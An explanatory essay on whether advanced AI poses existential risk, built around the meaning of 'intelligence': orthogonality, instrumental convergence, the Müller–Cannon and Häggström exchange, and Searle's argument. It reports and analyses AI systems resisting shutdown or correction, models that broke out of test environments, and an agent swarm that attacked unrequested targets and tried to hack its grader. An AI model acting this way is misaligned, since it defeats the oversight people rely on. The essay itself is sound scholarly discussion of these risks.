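# Is advanced AI an existential danger? How the answer depends on what "intelligence" means

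## What is being argued about

The debate over existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is about whether machines that outthink people could end humanity or permanently take away its control of its future. Those who think they could include some of the researchers who build the most capable systems. Critics reply that AI is at worst a familiar kind of danger, like a criminal or a wild animal, or that it is only a tool and does harm only through its users. Much of the disagreement arises because participants mean different things by "intelligence".

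### From Turing to the autumn of 2026

The worry is about as old as the field. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes the British mathematician Alan Turing, who warned in 1951 that a thinking machine "might think more intelligently than we do". Turing thought people would feel humbled as a species even if they could still switch it off. He went further in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, saying that people should expect machines to take control at some stage.

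The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine that surpassed every person at intellectual work would also design better machines, since designing machines is intellectual work, and that those machines would design better ones again. Good called this an "intelligence explosion", and called the first such machine the last invention people would need to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He thought it more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century, but nobody did. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, took up Good's idea and expected greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030.

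The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed these warnings into an argument, first in *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) and then for a general audience in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He uses "superintelligence" to mean a system that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains.

The dispute became front-page news again in September 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and wrote on X that Anthropic and its rival OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Over the summer, both companies had disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's alignment science, the study of how to make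 AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. According to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026), Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years at more than 10% (Tom's Hardware, *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*).

Anthropic's chief executive joined the debate on 12 September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on companies to make AI more capable at a slower pace, but not to halt training. Amodei gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up the building of the next AI, and a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents (systems that take a series of actions toward a goal) had attacked computers that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei proposed putting outside evaluators inside each company, setting common limits among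 companies in democratic countries, and trying to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments. Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, reported that leaders of other large AI companies also supported a slowdown.

In the backlash that followed, Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (October 2026) described extinction by AI as a story that the industry had imposed on the public, and objected less to the probabilities than to the framing. Other critics suspected that the warnings were a sales pitch, a distraction from present harms, or a bid for rules that only large companies could meet. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, answered that researchers without company ties are just as worried, and that Amodei was already discussing the danger in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. This is good evidence that the warnings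 are sincere, but much weaker evidence that they are right, since sincere people can all believe the same bad argument.

### Existential and catastrophic risk

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of humanity permanently losing control of its future. Catastrophic risk is a wider category that covers any risk of very large and lasting damage, including damage humanity could survive. A world war that killed hundreds of millions of people would be catastrophic, but not existential if the survivors could rebuild. If people lived comfortably but humanity could never again decide anything important for itself, that would be an existential catastrophe, even if nobody had died.

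Philosophers have not settled exactly what counts as an existential catastrophe. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, surveys several definitions, which differ, for instance, on whether what is lost is humanity's potential or the expected value of its future. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, prefer to keep the term mainly for extinction, because that is what the public mostly discusses. They also show that both sides of the debate use terms loosely. Joy Buolamwini, who criticises the focus on existential risk, moves between lethal weapons, individual deaths and structural violence without distinguishing them. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who warns of extinction, appears to use "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" as synonyms.

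The looseness matters because a case for catastrophic risk is not yet a case for existential risk. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, which humanity would survive. To argue that such an attack would lead to the end of humanity, one must also claim that the damage would keep growing as the systems improved, that nobody could stop it in time, and that there would be no recovery. Hubinger's 10% is about extinction, so it depends on those additional claims.

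Refuting the argument for existential risk would not show that AI is safe. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reject the standard version of that argument but grant that badly designed or badly used AI could cause very significant damage. They also accept that a disaster of this size deserves discussion even if its probability is very small.

### The basic argument

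Versions of the argument differ in length, but most come down to this:

1. Machines may come to exceed human intelligence.
2. These machines may have goals that conflict with ours.
3. Greater intelligence would give them power over us.
4. So they may destroy humanity or permanently disempower it.

Good's intelligence explosion is the traditional reason for expecting machines to pass the human level and keep improving. Ordinary research could also get there, more slowly, but the explosion explains why many proponents expect little time for correction. Amodei is claiming that this explosion has begun when he reports that AI is starting to build its successors.

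Much of the rest of the argument depends on two of Bostrom's theses, as *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) also observes. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. In Bostrom's deliberately silly examples, a brilliant machine might care only about counting the grains of sand on one island, or about making as many paperclips as possible. The instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means, such as resources and survival. The sand-counter and the paperclip-maker would both do better with more computers and would both fail if somebody switched them off, so either could come into conflict with humanity without hating anyone.

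The orthogonality thesis is weaker than readers often assume. Bostrom presents it as a claim about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not about which goals engineers will produce. To argue that conflict is likely, proponents add that people are bad at specifying what they want. Swoboda and colleagues give the example of King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then could not eat. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) describes a more recent case in which developers trained a program to collect points in a computer race, expecting this to teach it to win. The program went round in circles collecting points instead of heading for the finish.

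If a harmless racing program does the wrong thing, its developers can try again. Instrumental convergence is the argument's reason for thinking they could not do so with a superintelligence. When people notice that a powerful system is doing the wrong thing, they will try to shut it down or change its goal. Either step would stop the system from achieving its current goal, so it has a reason to resist. A system far better than people at planning and persuasion might foresee the attempt and prevent it.

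This last step is the most important to the argument and the least supported. A machine could have a reason to seek power without having the means to get it, and the reconstruction by Swoboda and colleagues reaches its conclusion by assuming that the machine has already improved itself to a level where humans cannot compete. The word "may" also limits the conclusion. If all the premises are about what may happen, so is the conclusion, and anyone who wants to defend a figure such as 10% needs evidence about how likely each step is.

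### The sceptics' dilemma

Many sceptics reject the whole picture with a dilemma. Either AI is really intelligent or it is not.

If advanced AI has no goals of its own, it is a tool, or at worst something like a bomb, dangerous only through use or accident. Brookings describes AI models, however capable, as "tools, not autonomous beings with their own goals and purposes". People have handled dangerous devices before, including nuclear weapons, so on this view the sensible response is to control who has AI and to build it carefully.

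Now suppose that AI is really intelligent. Then it is one more clever being, and societies already manage clever people, including wicked ones, through laws, police, rivals and people's dependence on one another. A truly intelligent being might also see that some goals are not worth pursuing. Swoboda and colleagues quote the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who doubts that a superintelligent system would be indifferent to human values such as the wrongness of killing everyone.

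Calling AI a tool implies that its goals come from people, but doesn't limit the damage it could do. Swoboda and colleagues identify two main routes to extinction in the literature: AI with goals of its own, and accident or misuse. They cite an AI system for designing medicines that researchers easily repurposed to generate thousands of potential chemical weapons. Brookings also warns that a superintelligent tool with a badly specified task could be extremely dangerous even without free will.

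The idea of "one more clever creature" is reassuring only if the creature is just a little cleverer than we are. Human institutions developed among people of roughly equal ability, none of whom could outplan everyone else combined. Vinge wrote that a machine of the kind Good described would no more be our tool than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees.

Proponents also reply more directly that AI could combine the worst features of both. It might pursue a fixed goal without fatigue, pity or second thoughts, as a machine does, while also planning, deceiving and getting around obstacles as a person does. It would also have advantages that neither bombs nor people have. Bostrom points out that software agents can make exact duplicates of themselves and might swap memories or download skills, so losing one copy would matter little to them as long as the goal survived. Vinge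 imagines a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than the jailers, and concludes that the prisoner would eventually escape.

Amodei interprets the incident with OpenAI's agents in roughly this way. He says they acted as a fanatically devoted collective, with some sacrificing themselves for the group's success, and tried to hack the program grading them. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. The episode is therefore some evidence that one system can be both single-minded and resourceful, but not that such a system could overpower a society.

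The sceptic can still deny that the combination is possible at higher levels of intelligence. A machine able to outwit humanity would have to understand people very well, including how they think about right and wrong, and it is odd to suppose that it could do this and never apply the same thinking to its own goal of making paperclips. Müller and Cannon mention this puzzle as the "singularity paradox", because the feared machine is superintelligent and dumb at the same time. Whether that is a contradiction or just an unpleasant possibility depends on what intelligence is.

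### Four meanings of "intelligence"

At least four meanings are in play.

- Understanding is a grasp of what words and things mean, which some philosophers tie to conscious experience. A nurse who has been in pain understands "it hurts" in a way that a program sorting patients' complaints by keyword does not.
- General intelligence is the whole range of human-like thinking abilities, including reflection on one's own goals. A lawyer shows it by learning Portuguese, mending a bicycle and then deciding that the career was a mistake.
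- Instrumental intelligence is skill at finding effective means to a given goal, whatever the goal is. A chess program has a narrow form of it, since it finds the winning move and cannot ask whether winning matters.
- Measured test performance is a score on a set of tasks. Two candidates who each answer 45 of 50 questions correctly are equals in this sense, even if one worked the answers out and the other had memorised them.

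People on both sides switch between these meanings. According to Brookings, the philosopher Shannon Vallor holds that general intelligence requires sentience, the capacity to feel, and that language models have nothing that could support it. If Vallor is right, today's models lack general intelligence however well they perform. But Coxon warned about systems that can "hack anything" and "acquire real power and resources", which describes instrumental intelligence, and a machine might have that without feeling anything. Proponents who point to record exam results make a similar mistake, because a high score does not by itself show that a system can achieve its goals in the world. Intelligence also may not be one quantity that can keep rising, a point on which Alexander and the psychologist Steven Pinker have disagreed.

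In 2012, Bostrom explicitly used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from ends to means. His 2014 definition of superintelligence, which covers "virtually all domains", sounds more like human ability on a larger scale. Müller and Cannon think that the basic argument fails because it needs the broad meaning to predict that machines will escape our control and the narrow one to say that they could have any goal.

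## Whether the argument uses "intelligence" in two senses

Müller and Cannon object to the logic of the argument for existential risk. They accept both claims on which they think it rests, as long as "intelligence" is read in the sense that suits each claim, but they deny that the conclusion follows. If they are right, the argument would remain invalid even if AI systems became more capable.

### Two premises, two senses

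Müller and Cannon boil the argument down to this:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk to humanity.

They call the opening premise the singularity claim. The premise about goals is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis.

People who defend the singularity claim usually imagine a machine with something like a human mind, but more capable in every way, as Bostrom did in 2014. Such a machine could outwit people in science, politics and conversation, so they would struggle to control it. Bostrom considers it irrelevant to this danger whether the machine would have the "true intentionality" that the philosopher John Searle said computers lack.

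The orthogonality thesis relies on instrumental intelligence. Müller and Cannon trace this idea to decision theory, which AI researchers adopted as their standard model of a rational agent. The agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility, which is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability given the action, summed over all outcomes. In symbols, EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o), where a is an action, o is an outcome, P is probability and U is the utility function, the agent's scale of values. A more intelligent agent estimates P better and searches through more actions. The utility function is set from outside the agent, and the formula has no step for revising it. On this model the orthogonality thesis is almost trivially true, because a designer can give the agent any utility function.

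Müller and Cannon label the two senses of "intelligence" in the argument's premises. The first premise is that generally superintelligent AI would be out of human control, and the second is that any level of instrumental intelligence can go with any goal. Together they imply nothing about the goals of a generally superintelligent machine, because the second premise is only about instrumental intelligence. The argument makes the same mistake as "Banks hold money, and the Thames has two banks, so the Thames holds money."

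Even if general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence, what is true of instrumental intelligence need not be true of general intelligence. For example, any level of skill with a scalpel can go with any attitude towards patients. But if being a good doctor takes both skill with a scalpel and concern for patients, a good doctor cannot have just any attitude. Similarly, the other abilities in general intelligence might limit which goals a machine could keep.

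To repair the argument, one has to use a single sense in both premises. Müller and Cannon try each sense in turn.

### If both premises mean general intelligence

The singularity claim then holds, but the orthogonality thesis becomes doubtful. People reflect on their goals and sometimes change them, including for moral reasons. Müller and Cannon think that even someone raised to count grains of sand could reconsider that goal. A machine that greatly exceeds human thinking should be able to do the same.

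Müller and Cannon offer four possible defences of the thesis. Intelligent agents might be unable to reflect on their goals, or they might be able to but not do it. They might also reflect on their goals but never revise them, or revise them but not act on the new ones. Müller and Cannon reply that humans sometimes do all three.

Examples of intelligent beings that revise their goals do not refute the orthogonality thesis, which is only about what is possible, just as the existence of thoughtful vegetarians does not prove that no thoughtful person eats meat. Reflection would guarantee safety only if it reliably led to goals compatible with human survival, and Müller and Cannon do not argue that it does. They even say that there are some arguments for thinking human extinction the ethically best outcome, though they do not advocate this position, and that a superintelligent being might come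 to accept those arguments. They add that it might act on this view without harming anyone, but that possibility does not guarantee safety.

Müller and Cannon also consider defending the orthogonality thesis by assuming that no goal is better than any other, so that reflection could not reveal a better one. They object that those who warn about AI neither state nor defend this relativism, and that it would make "risk" a matter of one's own ethics. They grant that a machine might instead see that its goals are wrong and lack the motivation to change them, but they ask whether a superintelligence without motivation would be dangerous at all. Here they confuse a lack of moral motivation with a lack of any motivation. A machine could be unmoved by morality and still be strongly motivated to make paperclips.

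### If both premises mean instrumental intelligence

Now the orthogonality thesis is secure, but the singularity claim is in doubt. Müller and Cannon point out that programs already play chess and Go far better than any human without endangering anyone. A chess program has no information about the world beyond the board's 64 squares, not even what the pieces look like. It would have to operate outside the game before it could become dangerous.

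In the usual stories, the machine does look beyond its assigned task. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro imagines a computer whose goal is to maximise its chess performance. Like Bostrom's sand-counter, it seeks computing power and its own survival. It might then study its opponents' psychology, and eventually decide that killing all humans is the safest way to achieve its goal.

Müller and Cannon call the range of things an agent treats as relevant its "frame", and illustrate the idea with an army. A foot soldier looks for good ways to carry out orders, while a general has to keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. In their view, a machine would need the general's ability to change frames before it could threaten humanity, and a machine with that ability could also reflect on its goals.

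The example supports their argument less than they suppose. A general who gives up a battle to win the war changes the means but not the end, and could do this brilliantly without ever asking whether the war was just.

Their most detailed illustration is "AlphaGo+++", an imaginary and massively improved version of the Go-playing program AlphaGo. They list fourteen thoughts and sort them as they think the argument for existential risk requires. Four are within the machine's reach:

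- It could win by bribing its human opponent, so it should rob a bank for the money.
- It cannot win if somebody turns it off.
- The more it dominates the world, the better its chances.
- It should kill all humans, because that would improve its chances of winning.

The other ten thoughts are supposed to be inaccessible. They include the ideas that winning by superior play is more honourable than winning by bribery, that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, that stabbing people hurts them and should therefore be avoided, and that some things matter more than winning at Go.

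Müller and Cannon write that the line between the two groups "seems to be arbitrary". A machine that sees bank robbery as a way to win at Go already understands a good deal about banks, money and human weakness. They ask why it could work out that these things are relevant to Go but not that its goal should be reconsidered. They conclude that no notion of intelligence is both broad enough to make a machine a threat to humanity and narrow enough to exclude ethical reflection. But they allow that there may be a continuum between the two, and that engineers might find a technical "middle way".

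They still grant that instrumental AI poses a danger, perhaps a catastrophic one, if people design or use it badly. But they say that this danger would not come from general superintelligence or a singularity, and that the problem of control would be very different. They also acknowledge that they may have made a mistake or missed a better argument.

### Häggström's reply

Olle Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, replied within months. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (Häggström 2021) argues that both premises need only instrumental intelligence. Häggström finds it hard to name any aspect of intelligence that does not serve some goal, so he proposes treating all intelligence as instrumental. On this view, a machine might reason about ethics, psychology or its own design entirely in order to make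 paperclips.

Häggström answers the Go example by distinguishing two meanings of "accessible". A thought may be accessible in the sense that the machine can consider it, or in the sense that the machine can also come to accept it as true. A superintelligence can consider all fourteen thoughts, since people can. But it won't accept a thought that is false. He compares the claim that the moon is made of green cheese, which an agent becomes less likely to accept as it grows more intelligent. For a machine that values only victories at Go, "killing all humans has negative utility, everything else being equal" is also false, because if the number of victories stays the same, the utility of the killing is exactly zero.

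The formula for expected utility shows why. Suppose the machine gives a win the value 1 and anything else the value 0, and has a 90% chance of winning by honest play and a 99% chance by bribery. The expected utilities are 0.90 and 0.99, so it chooses bribery. If it learns that someone may switch it off, the probabilities change, because it cannot win while it is off. If it learns that the robbery would terrify the bank's cashiers, it knows more about the outcome, but a win with terrified cashiers still counts as 1. For this kind of machine, then, the line between bribery and survival on one side and honour and other people's pain on the other is not arbitrary, because only the first two affect whether it wins.

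Müller and Cannon put the boundary in slightly the wrong place, though. Keeping promises can be useful to a machine that will need people's trust again, so the machine might accept that thought on instrumental grounds. This is not very reassuring, since the machine would break its promises as soon as keeping them stopped being useful.

Häggström considers four ways such a machine might keep pursuing its original goal. He rules out that it would be unable to reflect on its goals, because a superintelligence can do so by definition. He also rules out that it would adopt a new goal but not act on it, because a machine's goal is whatever it acts to achieve. He leaves open how often it would reflect on its final goal, the one it pursues for its own sake, and thinks the answer may depend on its design.

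Häggström does have an argument about whether an AI would revise its goal. Bostrom's paperclip maximiser would turn the whole world into paperclips, people included. If something prompted it to wonder whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal, it would judge "better" by the number of paperclips. Switching would almost always result in fewer of them, so it would keep its goal. Häggström calls this goal integrity (also known as goal preservation) and counts it as a case of instrumental convergence.

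There are exceptions. In one of his stories, a more powerful AI captures the maximiser and reads its code. If the maximiser agrees to care about ecosystems instead of paperclips, its captor will build and maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips the size of Mount Kebnekaise. If it refuses, the captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip it finds. The maximiser rewrites its goal because doing so will result in more paperclips.

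The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine could not rise above its narrow outlook. Häggström answered that if it did, maximising paperclips had never been its goal. Its real goal must have been to make paperclips until something worthier came along. This answer is consistent, but it makes the goal stable by definition and leaves open whether anyone could build a machine with such a goal. Häggström concedes that there is "a bit of circularity" here, because he is assuming that stable final goals of this kind are possible.

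People do seem to change even their deepest aims, which is a problem for Häggström. He suggests that they may try out one goal after another because they lack clear insight into what they want. Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, defends the orthogonality thesis by suggesting that a person's final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody revises. Hunger strikers are a difficulty for that suggestion. Dung also argues, more modestly and more plausibly, that intelligence and goals might be independent in machines even if they are not in humans.

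### What moral realism would change

Häggström's treatment of the Go list assumes that "better" means better by the machine's own standard. Moral realists disagree because they hold that there are objective moral truths, so that killing everyone would be wrong whatever one's goals. If they are right, a machine that is very good at discovering truths might discover that killing everyone is wrong.

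Häggström replies that moral realism alone would not protect anybody. Suppose the true morality is the Ten Commandments. The Go machine could work out that killing all humans would violate them and still do it, because its goal is to win at Go. For morality to stop it, any sufficiently intelligent agent would have to be able to learn the moral truth, and any such agent that learned it would have to act on it. The second condition draws on moral internalism, the view that moral judgement brings motivation with it. Häggström calls the combination of moral realism and these two conditions the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He admits that if it is true, most of his defence fails, and one could expect the paperclip maximiser to give up paperclips.

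Dung cites a 2020 survey of philosophers in which about 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two views were unrelated, about 27% would hold both. Dung thinks that moral realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the true share is probably lower. Many internalists hold only that moral judgement motivates people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and that other motives can outweigh that motivation.

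Dung argues that even strong internalism would not make a superintelligence safe. A professor of moral philosophy might write excellent papers on ethics and feel no pull at all to behave well. Internalists can accept that such people exist, but they say that the professor's statements are not sincere moral judgements, because the motivation is missing. If a superintelligence said that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, internalists would conclude only that it had not really made a moral judgement.

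A Kantian could answer that the professor is irrational, and that a perfectly rational being would be moved by what it knows. This is a serious position in ethics, but it builds responsiveness to morality into the meaning of "rational". A definition cannot settle whether a machine without that kind of rationality could plan well enough to be dangerous.

The Tall Order might not save humanity even if it were true. Häggström recalls Bostrom's point that if the true morality were to maximise pleasure, a perfectly moral superintelligence would have strong reasons to convert matter into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram, and human brains are far from the best arrangement. Bostrom proposed that people who could still choose the machine's values might compromise by giving up almost the whole accessible universe to pleasure but keeping the Milky Way for humans and animals.

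### Brilliant and stupid at once

A less technical version of the objection is that the feared machine is a contradiction. Pinker (2019), in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, discusses an AI that is told to maintain the water level behind a dam and so floods a town, and one that is told to make people happy and so puts everybody on a dopamine drip. He calls such scenarios "self-refuting" because the AI would have to be brilliant enough to rewire brains but so "imbecilic" that it misunderstood a simple request. In his view, intelligence includes choosing the action that best satisfies conflicting goals and working out what a speaker means.

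The investor Marc Andreessen says on the page for *EP 50* of Aarthi and Sriram's podcast that people can already discuss morality with a language model, and that the model does so with sophistication. It is hard to imagine a far better system failing to notice that nobody wanted the dopamine.

The standard reply is that an advanced AI would notice that its goal differs from what its programmers meant, but wouldn't care. Bostrom says in *Superintelligence* that an AI might understand perfectly well what its programmers meant, but its goal is still what they wrote into it. Similarly, a tax lawyer who exploits a loophole usually knows what the legislature intended, and nobody would call the lawyer stupid for exploiting it.

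Pinker's own essay supports this reply. Pinker defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and says that the goals are "extraneous to the intelligence". He is arguing against the fear that clever machines will want to dominate us, but his view is very close to the orthogonality thesis. If goals are extraneous, intelligence alone cannot make a machine care about the people below the dam. It can weigh their lives against the water level only if its goals already give their lives some value.

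Pinker makes a stronger argument when he says that engineers test what they build and would not hand control of the world to an untested machine. This argument doesn't depend on what intelligence is, but it could fail if the machine behaved well only while people were testing it.

Language models have also made the "knows but doesn't care" reply less decisive. In the older stories, programmers had to write down a goal before the machine understood much. Developers now start with a model that has a fair grasp of what people mean, and can try to train it to act on that understanding. *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, a page on the companion website to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, answers that nobody knows how to make an AI robustly pursue one particular concept among the many it has. The page notes that ChatGPT will say one should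 not egg on psychotic people, yet has done so itself. This is good evidence that a model can act against the moral views it states, but much weaker evidence that a machine would have one fixed, inhuman goal.

### Possible minds and likely minds

The exchange so far has mostly been about the weak orthogonality thesis, that a highly intelligent machine with terrible goals is possible. The strong thesis is that such machines are likely. Salib and Goldstein (2025) observe in *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* that the classic arguments generally use a strong version. The reasoning is that if goals have nothing to do with capabilities, one can treat an AI's goal as a random draw from all possible goals, few of which are compatible with human survival.

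Even a harmless-looking goal might not be among those few. In one version of the paperclip story, the AI has to make exactly one million paperclips. It makes them but can never be completely certain that it counted correctly, so it keeps checking until it has turned the solar system into counting equipment.

The weak point in the strong thesis is its assumption of a random draw. Even if any combination is possible, it doesn't follow that all combinations are equally likely. A bridge could be built from almost any material, but builders don't pick one at random. Developers likewise choose their training methods, and they want products that people can use. Salib and Goldstein add that language models learn by imitating human text and mostly seem to have vaguely human-like goals in conversation.

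There is also some evidence that intelligence and decency go together. Dung discusses the philosopher Peter Railton, who points to cognitive deficits in psychopaths and suggests that sensitivity to moral features may develop together with other kinds of learning. If so, engineers could not easily remove one without damaging the other. In a short summary of the same paper, Dung repeats the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists of the twentieth century supported Nazism. But the regime had driven many scientists out of their posts, which gave them reason enough to oppose it. All of these examples are also human, and a machine need not have the feelings that humans developed over their long history as social animals.

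Evidence from machine learning points the other way. In reinforcement learning, developers train a system by rewarding some results and not others. Dung notes that a system can become excellent at earning almost any reward, however silly, and suggests that the reward determines its final goal. This supports the weak thesis well but the strong thesis only in part, because most of the examples come from games, and Dung leaves open whether training on an arbitrary reward could also produce the ability to solve a wide range of complex real-world problems. A system might also finish training with a goal other than the reward.

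Salib and Goldstein think reinforcement learning could make it less reassuring that language models learn by imitating humans. Developers of reasoning models start with a language model and reward it for correct answers in fields such as mathematics, where a computer can check them. This resembles the training of game-playing programs such as AlphaZero, whose strategies can look alien to people. A model that began by imitating humans might therefore drift from human-like goals.

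The companion website to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* defends something close to the strong thesis. Its page *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* argues that an AI could behave nicely 95% of the time today without this leading to a good future. It gives the example of a superintelligence that shares every human value except the love of novelty, and so repeats the same "best" day for ever. The page calls this outcome implausible, since engineers who could get that close would probably avoid the mistake. The example shows at most that a small error in values could matter a great deal, and leaves open how large the errors will be.

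Häggström credits the researcher Stuart Armstrong with the idea of asking where a machine's goal could settle if the machine kept revising it. It could settle almost anywhere according to the orthogonality thesis, but in only one place according to the Moral Realism Tall Order. An intermediate possibility is that it could settle in a few places, some good for people and some not. Developers would then have to start the machine close enough to a good one.

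The weak thesis is enough for the argument to conclude that the existential risk is greater than zero, given that a superintelligence might escape human control, but it isn't enough to support a figure such as 10%. Suppose there is a 50% chance that somebody builds a superintelligence that people cannot control. The total risk reaches 10% only if there is a 20% chance that such a machine would have goals that lead to an existential catastrophe. The weak thesis implies only that this chance isn't zero. The random draw would make it close to one, which is far more than the argument needs and more than anyone has shown.

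Häggström accepts that his defence shows only that the risk is nonzero. He puts the chance of an AI-related existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at around 10%, and gives his reasons for that number in a separate book.

### What survives

Müller and Cannon are right that the argument, as they state it, uses "intelligence" in two senses, but wrong that no single sense can work in both premises. Häggström describes a machine that has a fixed goal and can pursue it by a wide range of means, including ones that take a good understanding of people. Nobody has found a contradiction in that description without assuming that knowing what is right compels an agent to do it.

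The resulting argument is more modest. Its singularity claim is now that a system with broad instrumental intelligence could escape human control. That claim no longer follows from a definition, so it needs its own evidence. Some of that evidence would have to concern power, including the theorems about when agents seek it. The argument's claim about goals needs evidence from training, because being able to describe a machine coherently is no reason to expect such a machine. If "intelligence" means general intelligence, the danger depends on where a machine's reflection would lead, and philosophers cannot say. A high test score alone does not show what a machine's goals are.

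Definitions also seem to cause little of the public disagreement. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used several language models to compare optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk by guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. They looked for the root disagreements, those that would remain if the guests settled everything else. On average, about 40% of these concerned what causes what, about 26% concerned forecasts, and another 30% concerned present facts or values, leaving roughly 4% for definitions. The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for instance, both regard extinction as unacceptable but disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a failure. The method compares one speaker with another, so it could miss the fault that Müller and Cannon describe, where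 a single speaker changes the meaning of a word halfway through an argument.

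## Whether a machine must understand anything to be dangerous

Both sides of the dispute over the Go machine assume that a computer could know about banks and people. John Searle denied that a computer could know anything, and concluded that nobody needs to fear the machines in Bostrom's book. If Searle was right, the argument for existential risk fails regardless of what goals a machine would have.

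### Searle's argument

Searle reviewed *Superintelligence* in The New York Review of Books in October 2014, under the title "What Your Computer Can't Know". The review depends on a distinction between what is observer-independent and what is observer-relative. A mountain is observer-independent because it would exist even if nobody had ever thought about it, while a banknote's status as money is observer-relative because it depends on people treating it as money. Searle held that human consciousness is observer-independent and that computation is observer-relative. COVE's *John R. Searle, “What Your Computer Can’t Know” (2014)*, a short guide to the review, gives the example of a computer that adds 2 and 2. Currents flow and a shape appears on a screen, but this is addition only because somebody reads the shape as the number four.

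Searle also thought that a computer has intelligence only relative to an observer. MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) quotes his main passage on motives, in which he says that anyone who fears a malicious superintelligence must suppose that its malice is real, and that malice cannot be real without consciousness. He writes that computers have, "literally speaking, no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency". In *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords*, Levine summarises Searle's conclusion that computers endanger us only when people misuse them, as people can misuse fire or nuclear reactions.

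The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A computer could set out to destroy us only if it had motives of its own.
2. Only a conscious being has motives of its own.
3. Running a program does not make a computer conscious.
4. So no computer will set out to destroy us just because of the program it runs.

Searle's best-known argument for the claim about programs is the Chinese room, a thought experiment from 1980. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He looks up the characters by shape, copies out the ones the rulebook prescribes, and passes back answers so good that the people outside think he knows Chinese, though he understands none of it. A computer also handles symbols by rule, so Searle concluded that no program is enough for understanding. Many philosophers reply that the whole system of man, room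 and rulebook might understand Chinese even though the man does not.

Whether a machine is dangerous does not depend on who wins that dispute. Searle's story assumes the answers are good. Suppose the people outside ask how to break into a bank's computers and receive correct instructions. The bank is in as much trouble as if a fluent speaker had written them. If the thought experiment succeeds, it shows that competent behaviour is possible without understanding, which is close to what people who warn about AI have in mind.

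### The reply from behaviour

Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell both reject the idea that a machine needs real motives to be a threat. In defining superintelligence, Bostrom explicitly leaves open whether it has conscious experience. In a note that Müller and Cannon quote, he adds that a machine could have true intentionality (thoughts that are really about something), which Searle denies. But his subject is what would lead to a superintelligence and what it would then do.

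Russell was answering the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who had called AI a tool and not a threat because nobody was close to building a machine with intentions. Russell wrote that the main worry was the ability to make high-quality decisions, as measured by expected utility, rather than "spooky emergent consciousness". MIRI, a research institute that has long warned about superintelligence, adds that Searle and Brooks were arguing against a film plot in which a machine becomes increasingly human until it resents its masters. Bostrom's machine only becomes better at planning and at science, and need not become more like a person.

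Russell also explains how a system could cause harm without malice. A system that controls n variables, but whose objective depends on only k < n of them, will often push the remaining variables to extreme values. Suppose a program runs a cement works beside a river that carries 50 units of water a day. It draws w units and leaves r, so w + r = 50, and each unit it draws yields two tonnes of cement. If the objective counts only cement, the best plan is w = 50 and r = 0, and the river runs dry. The program needs no hostility towards fish, or even a concept of fish, to do this. If the owners then count each unit left in the river as three tonnes of cement, the program leaves all the water in the river and the works stands idle.

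A chess program wins without wanting to. Searle could object that winning at chess is observer-relative, since without people who know the rules there would only be pieces of wood on a board. That objection is fair for chess, but it does not apply to floods or power cuts. If the voltages in a computer open the gates of a dam, the town below floods whether or not anybody regards the machine as computing, because the voltages and the gates do not depend on observers.

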